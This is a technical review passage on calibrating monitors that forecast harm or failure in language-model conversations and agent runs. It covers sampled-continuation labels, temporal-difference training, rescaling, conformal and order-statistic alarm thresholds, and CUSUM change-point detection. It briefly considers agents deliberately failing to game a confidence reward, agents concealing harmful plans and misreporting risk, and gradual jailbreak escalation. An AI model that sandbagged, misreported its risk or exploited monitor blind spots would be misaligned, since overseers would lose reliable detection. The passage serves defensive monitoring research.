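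The labels are much less noisy. If q_t is 0.3, a copied label has a standard deviation of 0.46, while the harmful share of 16 independent continuations has one of 0.11. *ProbGuard* compares different sample sizes with a reference of 128 continuations:

| Continuations per prefix | Typical error of the label | Safe/unsafe decisions that change |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.101 | 5.6% |
| 16 | 0.071 | 3.6% |
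| 32 | 0.046 | 2.8% |
| 64 | 0.025 | 0.8% |

*ProbGuard* tests its method on three open-weight models and three sets of safety prompts. After ten tokens, the method had a lower Brier score than all 13 rivals in all nine combinations, and a lower ECE in eight. For Qwen3-8B on one set, its Brier score was 0.014, compared with 0.115 for the best rival. These scores compare each prediction with the sampled share instead of a single 0-or-1 outcome, so they can come much closer to zero than the Brier scores in the previous section. About 0.005 of the 0.014 is sampling noise in the labels, judging by the typical error for 16 continuations.

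The comparison is uneven because many of the competing methods are guardrails built to judge whether text is already unsafe. It also doesn't include a constant forecast, so it is hard to tell how much the low scores are due to the base rate.

Nearly all of *ProbGuard*'s improvement over the best rival seems to come from its training target and data. *ProbGuard* attributes its advantage to an unusual input, the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step, which the system reads in addition to learning from sampled labels. But a version that read only the chosen tokens had a Brier score of 0.016 on the same test and a lower ECE than the full system.

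In a test with six kinds of jailbreak, stopping responses after ten tokens cut the average success rate from 54% to 0.8% on one set of harmful requests and from 38% to 0.7% on another. The thresholds were those that maximised F1, which combines precision and detection rate, on validation data. The comparison includes no false-alarm rate for ordinary requests, so it doesn't show how this protection would affect normal users.

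The judge's errors go directly into the labels. *ProbGuard*'s judge flags 94.4% of harmful responses and 5.8% of harmless ones, according to the annotations in the data. If these rates held for every prefix, the expected label would be

0.944 q_t + 0.058 (1−q_t).

A prefix with no risk would then get an average label of about 0.06. Sampling more continuations reduces the random error but not this bias. The bias matters little when the risk is high, but in traffic where one conversation in several hundred is harmful, the judge's false positives would outnumber the real cases many times over.

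Kavumba and colleagues train their guardrail, StreamGuard, in a similar way, using four continuations from each of four models. On 813 unsafe responses, StreamGuard raised an alarm by the end of the first unsafe sentence in 92.6% of cases, compared with 89.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, which was trained to detect the onset of unsafe content. Their false-alarm rates on harmless responses that resemble unsafe ones were almost equal, at 4.5% and 4.6%. StreamGuard's detection was slightly better, but the comparison didn't test whether either guardrail's probabilities were accurate.

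Both systems continue a single response. In the phishing conversation, a continuation would also need to simulate the user's next messages, and a more persistent simulated user would produce a higher q_t. For an agent, every continuation has to start from an exact copy of the files and tools as they were at that step.

### Training each forecast towards the next one

Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, needs only one label per episode. It uses the monitor's next forecast as the target for the current one. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues apply it to robot policies, models that turn images and instructions into movements. They forecast success, but the loss has the same form if s_t is the risk of failure:

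Σ_{t<T} (s_t − s′_{t+1})² + (s_T − Y)².

Here s′ is the forecast of a frozen copy of the network, which they replace with the current version at intervals to keep training stable. If the monitor were a simple table of forecasts, each update would be

s_t ← s_t + η (s′_{t+1} − s_t) for t < T, and s_T ← s_T + η (Y − s_T),

with a small step size η. Only the last forecast moves towards the label. Over many passes, the information in the label travels back through the episode to the earlier forecasts.

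The advantage of temporal-difference learning is that conversations can share evidence. Suppose 100 conversations reach the same kind of situation, and 30 of them end in harm. Four of the 100 began with an unusual opening, and three of those four ended in harm. Copied labels give a risk estimate of 0.75 for this opening. Temporal-difference learning gives 0.3, because the opening leads to a situation in which 30% of conversations end in harm. The lower estimate is better if the three bad endings were due to chance, but worse if the opening reveals something about the user that the monitor doesn't take into account in later turns.

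The household-agent version of *ProbGuard* relies on the same kind of sharing. It groups an agent's circumstances into abstract states, learns from recorded runs how often one state follows another, and uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that the run stays safe.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained the same networks with copied labels and with temporal differences, then tested them on tasks absent from training. The outcome is again task completion, not harm. Counting their average results over 21 random splits gives a mixed picture:

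| Network and input | Brier score improved | AUROC improved |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, internal features | 5 of 6 tests | 3 of 6 |
| Feed-forward, internal features | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Recurrent, action probabilities only | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Temporal-difference training improved the accuracy of the probabilities, sometimes by a lot, but it improved the ranking of runs much less reliably. For a real robot arm, the Brier score of the network given only action probabilities fell from 0.344, which is worse than always forecasting 0.5, to 0.192. The feed-forward network, however, ranked runs worse in every test after the switch to temporal-difference training. Part of the improvement in accuracy may come from the loss, since the networks trained with temporal differences minimised squared error, which the Brier score measures, while the earlier ones minimised log loss.

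### Correcting scores after training

If a monitor ranks episodes well but gives the wrong probabilities, rescaling its scores may be enough to correct it. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each score by a constant fitted on held-out labels. For example, a constant of 2 changes a score of 0.99 to 0.91. Isotonic regression fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls as the score rises. If three equally large groups with rising scores have harm rates of 10%, 30% and 20%, it merges the last two and assigns both a probability of 25%.

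Calibration curves that use only the monitor's score must assign the same probability to any two prefixes with the same score. Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of prefixes, and isotonic regression can change it only by adding ties.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, test calibration on agents' finished runs, where failure means a wrong answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, temperature scaling cut the ECE of the agent's last-step confidence from 0.424 to 0.139 but left the AUROC at 0.61. Their method fits a logistic regression to 48 features of the token probabilities over the whole run. It lowered the ECE a little further, to 0.102, and raised the AUROC to 0.71, because the features contain information that the last-step confidence lacks.

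The raw scores of process reward models can be very inaccurate as probabilities. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested a leading open process reward model on solutions from six language models. They compared its scores with the share of sampled continuations that reached the correct answer. The ECE was between 0.10 and 0.28 on MATH500, a standard set of problems, and between 0.24 and 0.51 on harder competition problems from the AIME. In the worst case, overestimated success accounted for 97% of the squared error. A monitor that used these scores would greatly underestimate the risk of a wrong answer.

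One correction is to replace the model's last layer with one trained by quantile regression to predict several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. For the 10% quantile, the loss is 0.9 per unit when the forecast is too high and 0.1 per unit when it is too low. Minimizing this loss gives a cautious forecast that exceeds the true success rate in only 10% of cases. Training requires success rates from several continuations per prefix, because with a single 0-or-1 label the quantiles could only be 0 or 1.

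On AIME problems, the correction reduced the ECE to between 0.004 and 0.10. Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning (which replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin) did worse. These three methods worked best for weak models, whose success the scores overestimated almost everywhere.

The lowest of these errors are less impressive than they look. The weakest model solved only 0.4% of the AIME problems, so forecasting zero success for every prefix would give a Brier score of at most about 0.004, and the corrected forecasts scored 0.003. When Park and colleagues weighted every bin equally, however many forecasts it contained, the remaining error on AIME was between 0.13 and 0.40. The corrected model was therefore accurate mainly in the range where most of its forecasts fell.

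Correcting the scores was still useful in practice. Park and colleagues used the forecasts to decide how many solutions to sample for each problem, up to 64. With the original scores, the weakest model stopped after about one attempt and solved 23% of the MATH500 problems. With corrected scores, it solved 46%, nearly as many as when it made all 64 attempts, with 64% as many samples.

### Rewarding an agent for accurate confidence

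An agent can also learn to forecast its own result. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B state its confidence c in eventual success after every action. The main experiment used the household tasks of ALFWorld. The training method, called GRPO, samples six attempts at each task and reinforces whatever did better than the group's average. Each step earns a reward for the attempt's success and a further reward of

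1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y = 1 here means success. This is the Brier score turned into a reward, so honest confidence earns the most on average.

An agent that controls its own result could make that result more predictable by failing on purpose. With equal weights on success and accuracy, an honest agent with success probability p has an expected reward of p + 1 − p(1−p) = 1 + p², ignoring smaller terms for format and for the spread of the confidence values. This rises with p, so deliberate failure lowers the expected reward. In the experiment, the success rate stayed between 19% and 20%, about the same as before training.

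The confidence values became far more accurate. Across four variants of the reward, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, since failed attempts run much longer. Always stating 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the weakest variant did no better. Learning the base rate alone would therefore have produced at least 95% of the improvement in Brier score. Hathidara also attributes much of the drop to the base rate.

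The first three steps are a better test, because 20% of them belong to successful attempts. The constant forecast has a Brier score of 0.161 on these steps, and the trained agents scored lower, between 0.137 and 0.157, so they learned something beyond the base rate. Their AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

Hathidara then separated ranking different tasks from ranking attempts at the same task. The trained agents recognised earlier which tasks they would fail, but they were no better than before at telling a successful attempt at a task from a failed one. In a second environment, TextWorld, this latter ability did improve during the first few steps. The distinction would also matter for a safety monitor, because one that only learns which topics are risky will flag a novelist asking about fraud as well as a fraudster.

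Step counts are again a strong baseline. In a separate experiment on recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step number and output length outperformed the trained confidence, with an AUROC of 0.79 versus 0.68 on ALFWorld and 0.86 versus 0.72 on TextWorld.

All of these results concern failed tasks. Asking an agent for the probability that it will cause harm adds another problem, because an agent concealing a harmful plan could also misreport the risk.

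### Label cost, dependence on the model, and ranking

A monitor learns the risk for the model whose episodes it was trained on. Park and colleagues point out that a process reward model has no information about which language model will continue the solution, although the probability of success depends on it. On MATH500, the weakest of their six models solved 23% of the problems at the first attempt and the strongest solved 80%, so no single score for a shared prefix can be right for both.

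Kavumba and colleagues tested how much a harm monitor, StreamGuard, depends on the models that generate its continuations by changing only those models. With Llama 3 8B, StreamGuard raised timely alarms for 93.8% of unsafe responses and false alarms for 5.2% of harmless ones. With Qwen2.5 7B, the rates were 85.9% and 4.4%. A mixture of models gave a better balance between timely and false alarms, but a probability averaged across the mixture may not be correct for any one model in it.

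| Method | Labels needed | When the monitored model changes | Measured effect | Outcome tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied final label | One per episode | Collect and label new episodes | Detection at a fixed threshold | Harm |
| Sampled continuations | 16 continuations and verdicts per prefix | Resample from the old prefixes | Better scale and earlier detection | Harm |
| Temporal differences | One per episode | Collect and label new episodes | Better scale, mixed ranking | Robot task failure |
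| Correction curve | One per held-out episode | Refit the curve | Scale only | Wrong answers |
| Quantile regression | Several continuations per prefix | Resample and retrain the last layer | Better scale | Wrong answers |
| Reward for confidence | One automatic result per attempt | Train the agent again | Mostly scale, some ranking of tasks | Task failure |

Sampling 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens each generates up to 8,192 tokens per prefix, all of which the judge must then process. That may be practical for short chatbot replies, but much less so for agent runs that last hours. If the monitor already ranks episodes well, fitting a curve to labelled episodes corrects its probabilities with less compute. The fitted curve won't help detect harmful episodes that the original scores couldn't separate from harmless ones.

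## How is an alarm threshold set so that few harmless episodes are flagged?

Since an episode raises an alarm exactly when its highest score reaches λ, the only thing about it that matters for setting a threshold is

M = max(s_1, …, s_T).

For the phishing conversation, M is 0.93. The episode false-alarm rate is the probability that a harmless episode has M ≥ λ. To keep this rate at α = 5%, λ has to be the 95% quantile of M over harmless episodes, so that M stays below λ in 95% of them.

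*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses this reduction to monitor agents that may give a wrong answer. The reduction allows the scores within an episode to depend on each other in any way, and it doesn't require knowing the episode's length in advance, because M covers however many turns there were. It also works for any number the monitor can compute from the scores so far, such as a smoothed score or a running sum.

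Setting the threshold means estimating a quantile of the maximum scores from held-out harmless episodes. These episodes must have run to their natural end. If an older monitor halted some of them, their recorded maximum scores may be too low, which would make the new threshold too low as well.

### Why turns cannot count as separate samples

The methods below all assume that the harmless calibration episodes and the harmless episodes in later use are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. This holds if they are all independent draws from the same traffic. It fails if, for example, the calibration episodes come from paid testers and the later ones from customers.

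Turns of one conversation are not exchangeable with turns of another, because each prefix contains the previous one and scores may rise or fall systematically as a conversation goes on. Suppose 200 harmless conversations of ten turns each supply 2,000 scores, and 100 of those scores reach the threshold. The episode false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 5%, if the 100 scores all fall in ten conversations, to 50%, if each falls in a different conversation. The maximum score from each conversation is enough to set the threshold, because a conversation is flagged exactly when its maximum reaches the threshold.

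### A guarantee on average

*Conformal risk control* bounds the false-alarm rate averaged over possible calibration sets. For alarms, the proof uses only ranks. If n harmless calibration episodes and one new harmless episode are exchangeable, and no two have the same maximum score, then the new episode's maximum is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1.

Now place λ just above the (m+1)-th highest calibration maximum, so that m calibration episodes raise an alarm. The new episode raises one if and only if it ranks among the top m+1 of all n+1 episodes. The probability of this is

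(m+1)/(n+1).

Conformal risk control picks the lowest threshold at which (m + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, where n is the number of harmless calibration episodes, m is the number of those that raise an alarm, and α is the highest acceptable average false-alarm rate. With n = 200 and α = 5%, m can be at most 9, since 10/201 is 4.98%. Letting 5% of the calibration episodes raise an alarm would allow ten, and the average false-alarm rate would be 11/201, or 5.5%.

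Schirmer and colleagues write the same condition as

n/(n+1) · R(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α,

where R(λ) is the share of harmless calibration episodes that raise an alarm. The added 1/(n+1) treats the new episode as if it were certain to be a false alarm. In this form, the rule also works for other losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of an episode's turns that cross the threshold, as long as the loss never increases when λ rises.

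This guarantee is weak because it covers only the average false-alarm rate over possible calibration sets. Someone who deploys a monitor has one calibration set and one threshold, and the false-alarm rate at that threshold may be well above 5%.

### A guarantee with confidence 1−δ

The *order-statistic rule* picks λ so that the true false-alarm rate exceeds α for at most a share δ of calibration sets.

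Let q be the unknown threshold at which the true rate is exactly α. A chosen λ is too low if it lies below q. When λ sits just above the (m+1)-th highest calibration maximum, it lies below q exactly when at most m of the n calibration maxima exceed q. Each maximum exceeds q with probability α, so the number that do is binomial, and the chance of a bad threshold is

P(Bin(n, α) ≤ m).

The rule allows the largest number of alarms m for which this probability is at most δ. For n = 200 and α = 5%, the probability is 2.6% at m = 4 and 6.2% at m = 5. With δ = 5%, the rule allows four alarms, while conformal risk control allows nine.

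*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) introduced the rule for ordinary classifiers, and Sadhuka and colleagues apply it to episode maxima. Tong and colleagues also tested the obvious alternative of taking the lowest threshold that no more than 5% of the sample from the class to be protected from false alarms crossed. They simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 observations each, with about half the observations from that class, and roughly half of the resulting thresholds had a true error rate above 5%. Averaging the error over five folds, a common form of cross-validation, did not help.

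Sadhuka and colleagues note that the order-statistic rule also bounds the average false-alarm rate by α + δ. This bound is very loose. In the example it is 10%, while the true average is 5/201, or about 2.5%, by the rank argument above.

### Testing one threshold after another

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The hypothesis for each candidate threshold λ is that its false-alarm rate exceeds α, and rejecting that hypothesis certifies λ. If m of n harmless calibration episodes raise an alarm, a valid p-value is P(Bin(n, α) ≤ m), the probability of m or fewer alarms if the rate were exactly α.

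Testing more candidates raises the chance of certifying a bad one. If all N candidates were bad and the tests were independent, the chance of certifying at least one would be 1−(1−δ)^N, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out. For 100 candidates and δ = 5%, that is 99.4%. The Bonferroni correction tests each candidate at level δ/N instead. With 100 candidates, one is then certified only if its p-value is below 0.05%, which allows at most one alarm among the 200 calibration episodes.

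*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids this loss. It starts at the highest threshold, where false alarms are rarest, and works downwards, testing each candidate at the full level δ until one fails. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if it first certifies the highest bad one, which happens with probability at most δ. It therefore needs no correction, provided that the order was chosen without looking at the calibration data. In the example, the procedure stops when a fifth episode raises an alarm. On a fine grid of thresholds, it gives the same answer as the order-statistic rule.

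So for a single threshold and a yes-or-no alarm, *Learn then Test* adds nothing new. Its advantage is that it also covers losses that can go up and down as λ changes, and monitors with several settings to adjust. For losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues use a different p-value,

min( exp(−n·h(R, α)), e·P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR⌉) ),

where R is the average loss on the calibration set (capped at α in the first term), h(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1−a) log((1−a)/(1−b)), and ⌈nR⌉ is nR rounded up. Schirmer and colleagues base their high-confidence threshold on the same inequality. For plain alarms this is slightly wasteful. Four alarms in 200 give a p-value of 7.2% instead of 2.6%, so the method allows only three.

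The table compares these rules for 200 harmless episodes and α = δ = 5%, assuming no ties and a fine grid of candidates.

| Rule | Calibration alarms allowed | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% of the calibration set | 10 | 5.5% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 5.0% | 45% |
| Order statistic, or fixed sequence with the binomial p-value | 4 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
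| Fixed sequence with the general p-value | 3 | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Bonferroni over 100 candidates | 1 | 1.0% | 0.04% |

Conformal risk control keeps the false-alarm rate within 5% on average, but 45% of the teams that use it would end up above 5%. That may be fine for a company that recalibrates every week, since the errors average out over the year. A company that calibrates one monitor and leaves it running has no later calibrations to average over, so it has more reason to use the stricter order-statistic rule, even though that rule will catch fewer harmful episodes. This loss in detection shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 2,000 harmless episodes, conformal risk control allows 99 alarms and the order-statistic rule allows 83.

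Tied scores make all these rules stricter. A judge model that often outputs round numbers may give dozens of harmless episodes the same maximum score of 0.9, and a fixed threshold must then flag all of them or none. Sadhuka and colleagues break ties at random.

Labeling mistakes can also set the threshold too high. If five of the 200 episodes labeled harmless are actually harmful and have very high scores, they use up all four permitted alarms and push λ above the maximum score of nearly every truly harmless episode. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the monitor will miss more harmful episodes than necessary.

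### How many harmless episodes are enough

The strictest finite threshold these rules can choose lies just above the highest maximum in the calibration set. It is still too low if all n maxima happen to fall below q, which has probability (1−α)^n. A threshold with confidence 1−δ therefore exists only if (1−α)^n ≤ δ, or

n ≥ log δ / log(1−α),

a minimum that *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) also states for ordinary classifiers. With α = δ = 5%, 58 harmless episodes leave a 5.1% chance of a bad threshold and 59 leave 4.8%, so at least 59 are needed. With fewer, the procedure of Sadhuka and colleagues sets the threshold to infinity. The monitor then never raises a false alarm, because it never raises an alarm at all.

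Conformal risk control needs (0+1)/(n+1) ≤ α, which is a weaker condition.

| False-alarm budget α | Minimum for a guarantee on average | Minimum with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

At these minimum sizes, a single odd episode determines the threshold. For example, a novelist's unusually realistic fraud scene could push λ so high that the monitor misses most phishing conversations. The minimum makes a guarantee possible, but a useful detection rate usually requires several times as many episodes.

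### Bounding missed detections instead

The same argument works for harmful episodes, using a calibration set of harmful episodes. A harmful episode is missed if its maximum stays below λ, so a limit on misses sets an upper bound on λ. Suppose the calibration set has 100 episodes and at most 10% of harmful episodes may be missed on average. Conformal risk control allows m misses in the calibration set as long as (m+1)/101 ≤ 10%, so m can be at most 9, and λ can be as high as the tenth-lowest maximum in the set.

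The false-alarm target sets a lower limit on λ, and the miss target sets an upper limit. If λ must be above 0.50 to meet the first and at most 0.42 to meet the second, no threshold meets both. More calibration data can't fix this if the maximum scores of harmless and harmful episodes really overlap that much. The developer then has to relax one target or find a better score. When Schirmer and colleagues set thresholds for a low miss rate on mathematics problems, false alarms were correspondingly frequent.

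*Learn then Test* can check both targets together, passing a candidate only if the test for false alarms and the test for misses both reject. High thresholds favour one target and low thresholds the other, so it is unclear where a fixed sequence should begin. For such cases, Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points that share δ between them. If no candidate passes, the procedure returns none.

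Sadhuka and colleagues suggest controlling misses by swapping the two hypotheses. Taken literally, this produces a monitor that clears an episode once the evidence for harmlessness is strong enough. It limits how often failing episodes are cleared, but an episode that is never cleared counts as suspicious only at the end, so the swap alone doesn't provide early alarms. Schirmer and colleagues instead move the threshold on the maximum, which keeps the original alarm rule.

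Harmful episodes are also much harder to collect. If 1% of traffic is harmful, finding the 59 harmful episodes needed to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires labelling about 5,900 random episodes. Staged attacks are easier to collect, but the guarantee covers only attacks like those.

### Thresholds that change from turn to turn

A fixed threshold can flag long harmless episodes far more often than short ones. Suppose each turn of a harmless episode crosses λ with probability 0.5%, independently of the others, and that 90% of harmless episodes last 5 turns and 10% last 50. The overall episode false-alarm rate is 4.4%, within a 5% budget, but the rate is 2.5% for the short episodes and 22% for the long ones. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold also does not adjust for any upward or downward drift in scores with t.

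One alternative is to set a separate threshold λ_t for each turn. The simplest way to do this uses the *union bound*, which states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This method divides the budget α into parts α_1, α_2, … that add up to α, and sets each λ_t so that at most a share α_t of all harmless episodes crosses it at turn t. (Episodes that end before turn t count as not crossing.) The episode false-alarm rate is then at most α, however the turns depend on one another.

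Splitting α evenly across turns requires a lot of data. With ten turns and α = 5%, each turn gets 0.5%. Two hundred harmless episodes are then barely enough for a guarantee that holds on average, and each λ_t must lie above the highest calibration score at that turn. For 95% confidence in all ten thresholds together, each needs 99.5% confidence, which raises the minimum to 1,058 episodes, from 59 for a single threshold at α = 5%.

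The union bound also overcounts, because an episode that crosses at turns 7, 8 and 9 counts against the error budget three times although it raises only one alarm. The same problem arises in clinical trials when researchers check the results several times before the end, since each check is another chance to declare success by accident. The usual remedy is *error spending*, in which the researchers decide beforehand what total share of the error budget they may have used by each check.

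Let A(t) be the share of harmless episodes allowed to have raised an alarm by turn t, with A rising to α at the last turn. The threshold λ_t is set so that a share A(t) − A(t−1) of harmless episodes raises its *first* alarm at turn t. Because an episode can have only one first alarm, these shares add up exactly to the episode false-alarm rate, α.

With 1,000 harmless ten-turn episodes and α = 5%, the monitor can flag about 50 episodes in total. An even schedule allows five new flags per turn. The first threshold, λ_1, is set so that the five highest first-turn scores cross it. Those five episodes are then removed, λ_2 is set the same way using the other 995, and so on. A schedule for early warning might allow eight flags at each of the first five turns and two at each of the last five. This makes the monitor more sensitive early in a conversation, but the stricter later thresholds make it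 less sensitive to harm that only becomes visible late.

The guarantees derived above apply when only one number is adjusted, so they don't cover ten thresholds fitted to the same episodes. A safe solution is to use two sets of episodes. The first determines the shape of the thresholds, c_1, c_2, …, all of them positive. The second determines a single factor λ, and the monitor raises an alarm when s_t ≥ λ·c_t. The monitor then flags an episode exactly when the highest value of s_t/c_t reaches λ, so every rule for a fixed threshold applies to that maximum. The proof of Sadhuka and colleagues covers this case because it allows the monitor to use a different function of the scores at each turn.

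### Two monitors calibrated at the wrong level

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) uses a threshold shape and a single factor in a monitor for industrial maintenance agents. These agents read sensor data from a machine, estimate its remaining life and order repairs. An attacker might tamper with the sensor data, so the monitor compares each new estimate with those it recently accepted for the same machine. If the estimate has risen, or has fallen much faster than time has passed, the monitor sends the case to a human. Here a turn is one window of sensor data and an episode is the recorded history of one engine.

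Arunkumar and colleagues first calibrated on single windows, which failed for some versions of the monitor. They treated the windows as exchangeable and set thresholds that 5% of clean windows from ten engines should exceed. They then used conformal risk control to calibrate the factor on whole engine histories. The table gives the share of clean windows from 100 other simulated jet engines that each monitor sent to a human. For the second calibration, they set the factor on each half of the engines and tested it on the other half.

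| Accepted estimates the monitor remembers | Calibrated on windows | Calibrated on whole histories |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed range) | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 14.0% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

With a memory of five estimates, the window-level thresholds produced nearly three times the intended share of false alarms. For the engine at the 90th percentile, the monitor sent a third of clean windows to a human. Consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 operating cycles, which makes any estimate from ten engines unreliable, but overlap alone would not raise the average. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute the excess to a feedback loop. A rejected estimate stays out of the memory, so the monitor compares the next windows with outdated values and may reject those too. The monitor without a memory has no such loop, and it missed the target only slightly.

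Because of this feedback, accepting one more window changes every later comparison, so raising the threshold can occasionally increase the number of rejections. Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises with the threshold, so Arunkumar and colleagues replace the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any higher one. The replacement meets this requirement and is never smaller than the real loss.

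The window-level thresholds were fine with a memory of 30, so calibrating at the wrong level does not always cause harm, but when it will cannot be predicted from the window-level data. Correcting the thresholds can also make attacks easier. In simulated fleets observed until the machines failed, calibrating on whole histories cut the average share of false alarms from 9.8% to 3.3%. But the share of healthy windows in which a hidden attack could trigger an unnecessary repair rose from 7.6% to 12.3%.

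*ConfGuard* bounds the expected share of an engine's windows that go to a human. This is a weaker guarantee than a bound on the episode false-alarm rate. If every engine had one false alarm in 20 windows, the share would be 5%, even though every engine had raised a false alarm. To bound the episode rate for a monitor that halts a conversation at the first crossing, the loss would have to be 1 for any episode with an alarm and 0 otherwise.

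The jailbreak detectors of Qiu and Li show a larger failure. Both wrongly flagged about 11% of harmless complete prompts, but with the same thresholds applied at every turn, they wrongly flagged 22% to 100% of harmless conversations. The detector with the lower false-alarm rates compares a text with prototypes, which are typical harmful and harmless examples.

Part of the problem is that nobody had set these thresholds to meet a false-alarm budget. Qiu and Li chose the prototype detector's threshold to maximise accuracy on complete prompts, which does not hold the episode false-alarm rate to any particular level. The two measures had little relation across six versions of the detector that Qiu and Li saved during training, each with a newly chosen threshold. Accuracy on complete prompts stayed between 89% and 93%, while the episode false-alarm rate with the user's messages so far as input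 was 100% for the first version and between 18% and 38% for the others.

The false alarm rate also depended on the kind of harmless conversation. About half of the harmless test conversations contained harmful or toxic words but had a harmless goal. Given the user's messages so far, the final prototype detector flagged 45% of these and none of the 168 entirely innocent conversations. Calibrating only on innocent conversations would therefore have given a threshold that raised no false alarms in calibration but wrongly flagged many users like the novelist.

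Setting λ on the maximum scores of harmless conversations would have required no new kind of data. If about 37% of the 864 validation examples were harmless, as in the test set, there were roughly 316 such conversations, and conformal risk control would have let 14 of them raise an alarm. This would have limited the average false-alarm rate to 5% for either detector, provided the validation and test conversations were exchangeable. It would also have raised the thresholds, and Qiu and Li don't report detection rates at that setting.

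## How do change-point methods add up weak evidence across turns?

A threshold on the highest score doesn't account for how often an episode's scores come close to it. If a user leads a model towards harm in small steps, every turn may look only slightly suspicious, so that no score reaches λ. Change-point methods add up the evidence from successive turns, so a run of slightly suspicious turns can raise an alarm even if no single turn would.

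Change-point methods assume that an episode contains at most one change. The scores follow one distribution, p_0, before an unknown turn θ and another, p_1, from turn θ onwards. In a harmless episode, there is no change. *Quickest detection* is the problem of raising an alarm as soon as possible after θ while rarely raising one before it. An early use was factory inspection, where a machine works well until it develops a fault.

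### A running sum with a reset

The evidence in one score is its likelihood ratio, L_t = p_1(s_t)/p_0(s_t), which is how many times more probable the score is after the change than before it. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", adds up the logarithms of these ratios but never lets the total fall below zero. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + log L_t), with W_0 = 0.

The monitor raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold h.

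Suppose scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 in harmless turns, N(0,1), or 1 in harmful turns, N(1,1). Then log L_t = s_t − 0.5, so the sum falls by 0.5 on average in a harmless turn and rises by 0.5 on average in a harmful one. In this invented episode, the change from harmless to harmful comes at turn 6.

| Turn | s_t | log L_t | Plain sum | CUSUM W_t | Probability that the change has happened |
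|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.4 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.8 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −2.2 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −1.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 1.2 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 0.92 |

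Without the reset, harmless turns push the sum below zero, and later harmful turns have to cancel that negative total first. The plain sum is −2.2 when the change comes and takes three turns to get back above zero. After 100 harmless turns it would be near −50, and returning to zero would take about 100 harmful turns.

W_t equals the largest sum of log L over any run of turns ending at t, or zero if all of those sums are negative. CUSUM therefore tests every possible onset at once. When an alarm fires, the estimated onset is the turn after W_t was last zero. Here W_t was last zero at turn 5, so the estimate is turn 6, which is correct.

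### The probability that the change has already happened

Albert Shiryaev's method, published in 1963, gives a probability instead of a sum. It assumes that if the change has not come yet, it comes at the next turn with a fixed probability ρ. Let c_t be the probability, given the scores so far, that the change has happened by turn t. Each turn requires two calculations. The first allows for a change at this turn:

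c′ = c_{t−1} + (1−c_{t−1})ρ.

The second takes the new score into account:

c_t = c′L_t / (c′L_t + 1 − c′).

The last column of the table uses c_0 = 0 and ρ = 0.05. This value of ρ is pessimistic because it implies that 64% of 20-turn episodes turn harmful. With ρ = 0.001, the same ten scores give a final probability of 0.15 instead of 0.92. CUSUM doesn't need a value for ρ, but its output isn't a probability.

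Shiryaev's probability concerns harm that has already begun, so it differs from q_t, the probability of harm by the end of the episode. If n turns remain and the assumptions hold, then

q_t = c_t + (1−c_t)(1 − (1−ρ)^n).

At turn 7 of the example, c_7 is 0.38 and, with three turns left, q_7 is 0.47. However, n is rarely known during live monitoring.

### How long the sum takes to reach its threshold

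CUSUM can raise a false alarm by turn m only if the sum of log L from some starting turn reaches h. For any one starting turn, the product of the likelihood ratios has an expected value of 1 in harmless episodes, and the chance that it ever reaches e^h is at most e^(−h). With m possible starting turns, the chance of a false alarm within m turns is therefore at most

m·e^(−h).

For a 5% false-alarm budget over 20 turns, the threshold h has to be log(20/0.05) = log 400, or about 6. A harmful turn adds 0.5 to the running sum on average, so the alarm takes about 12 harmful turns to trigger.

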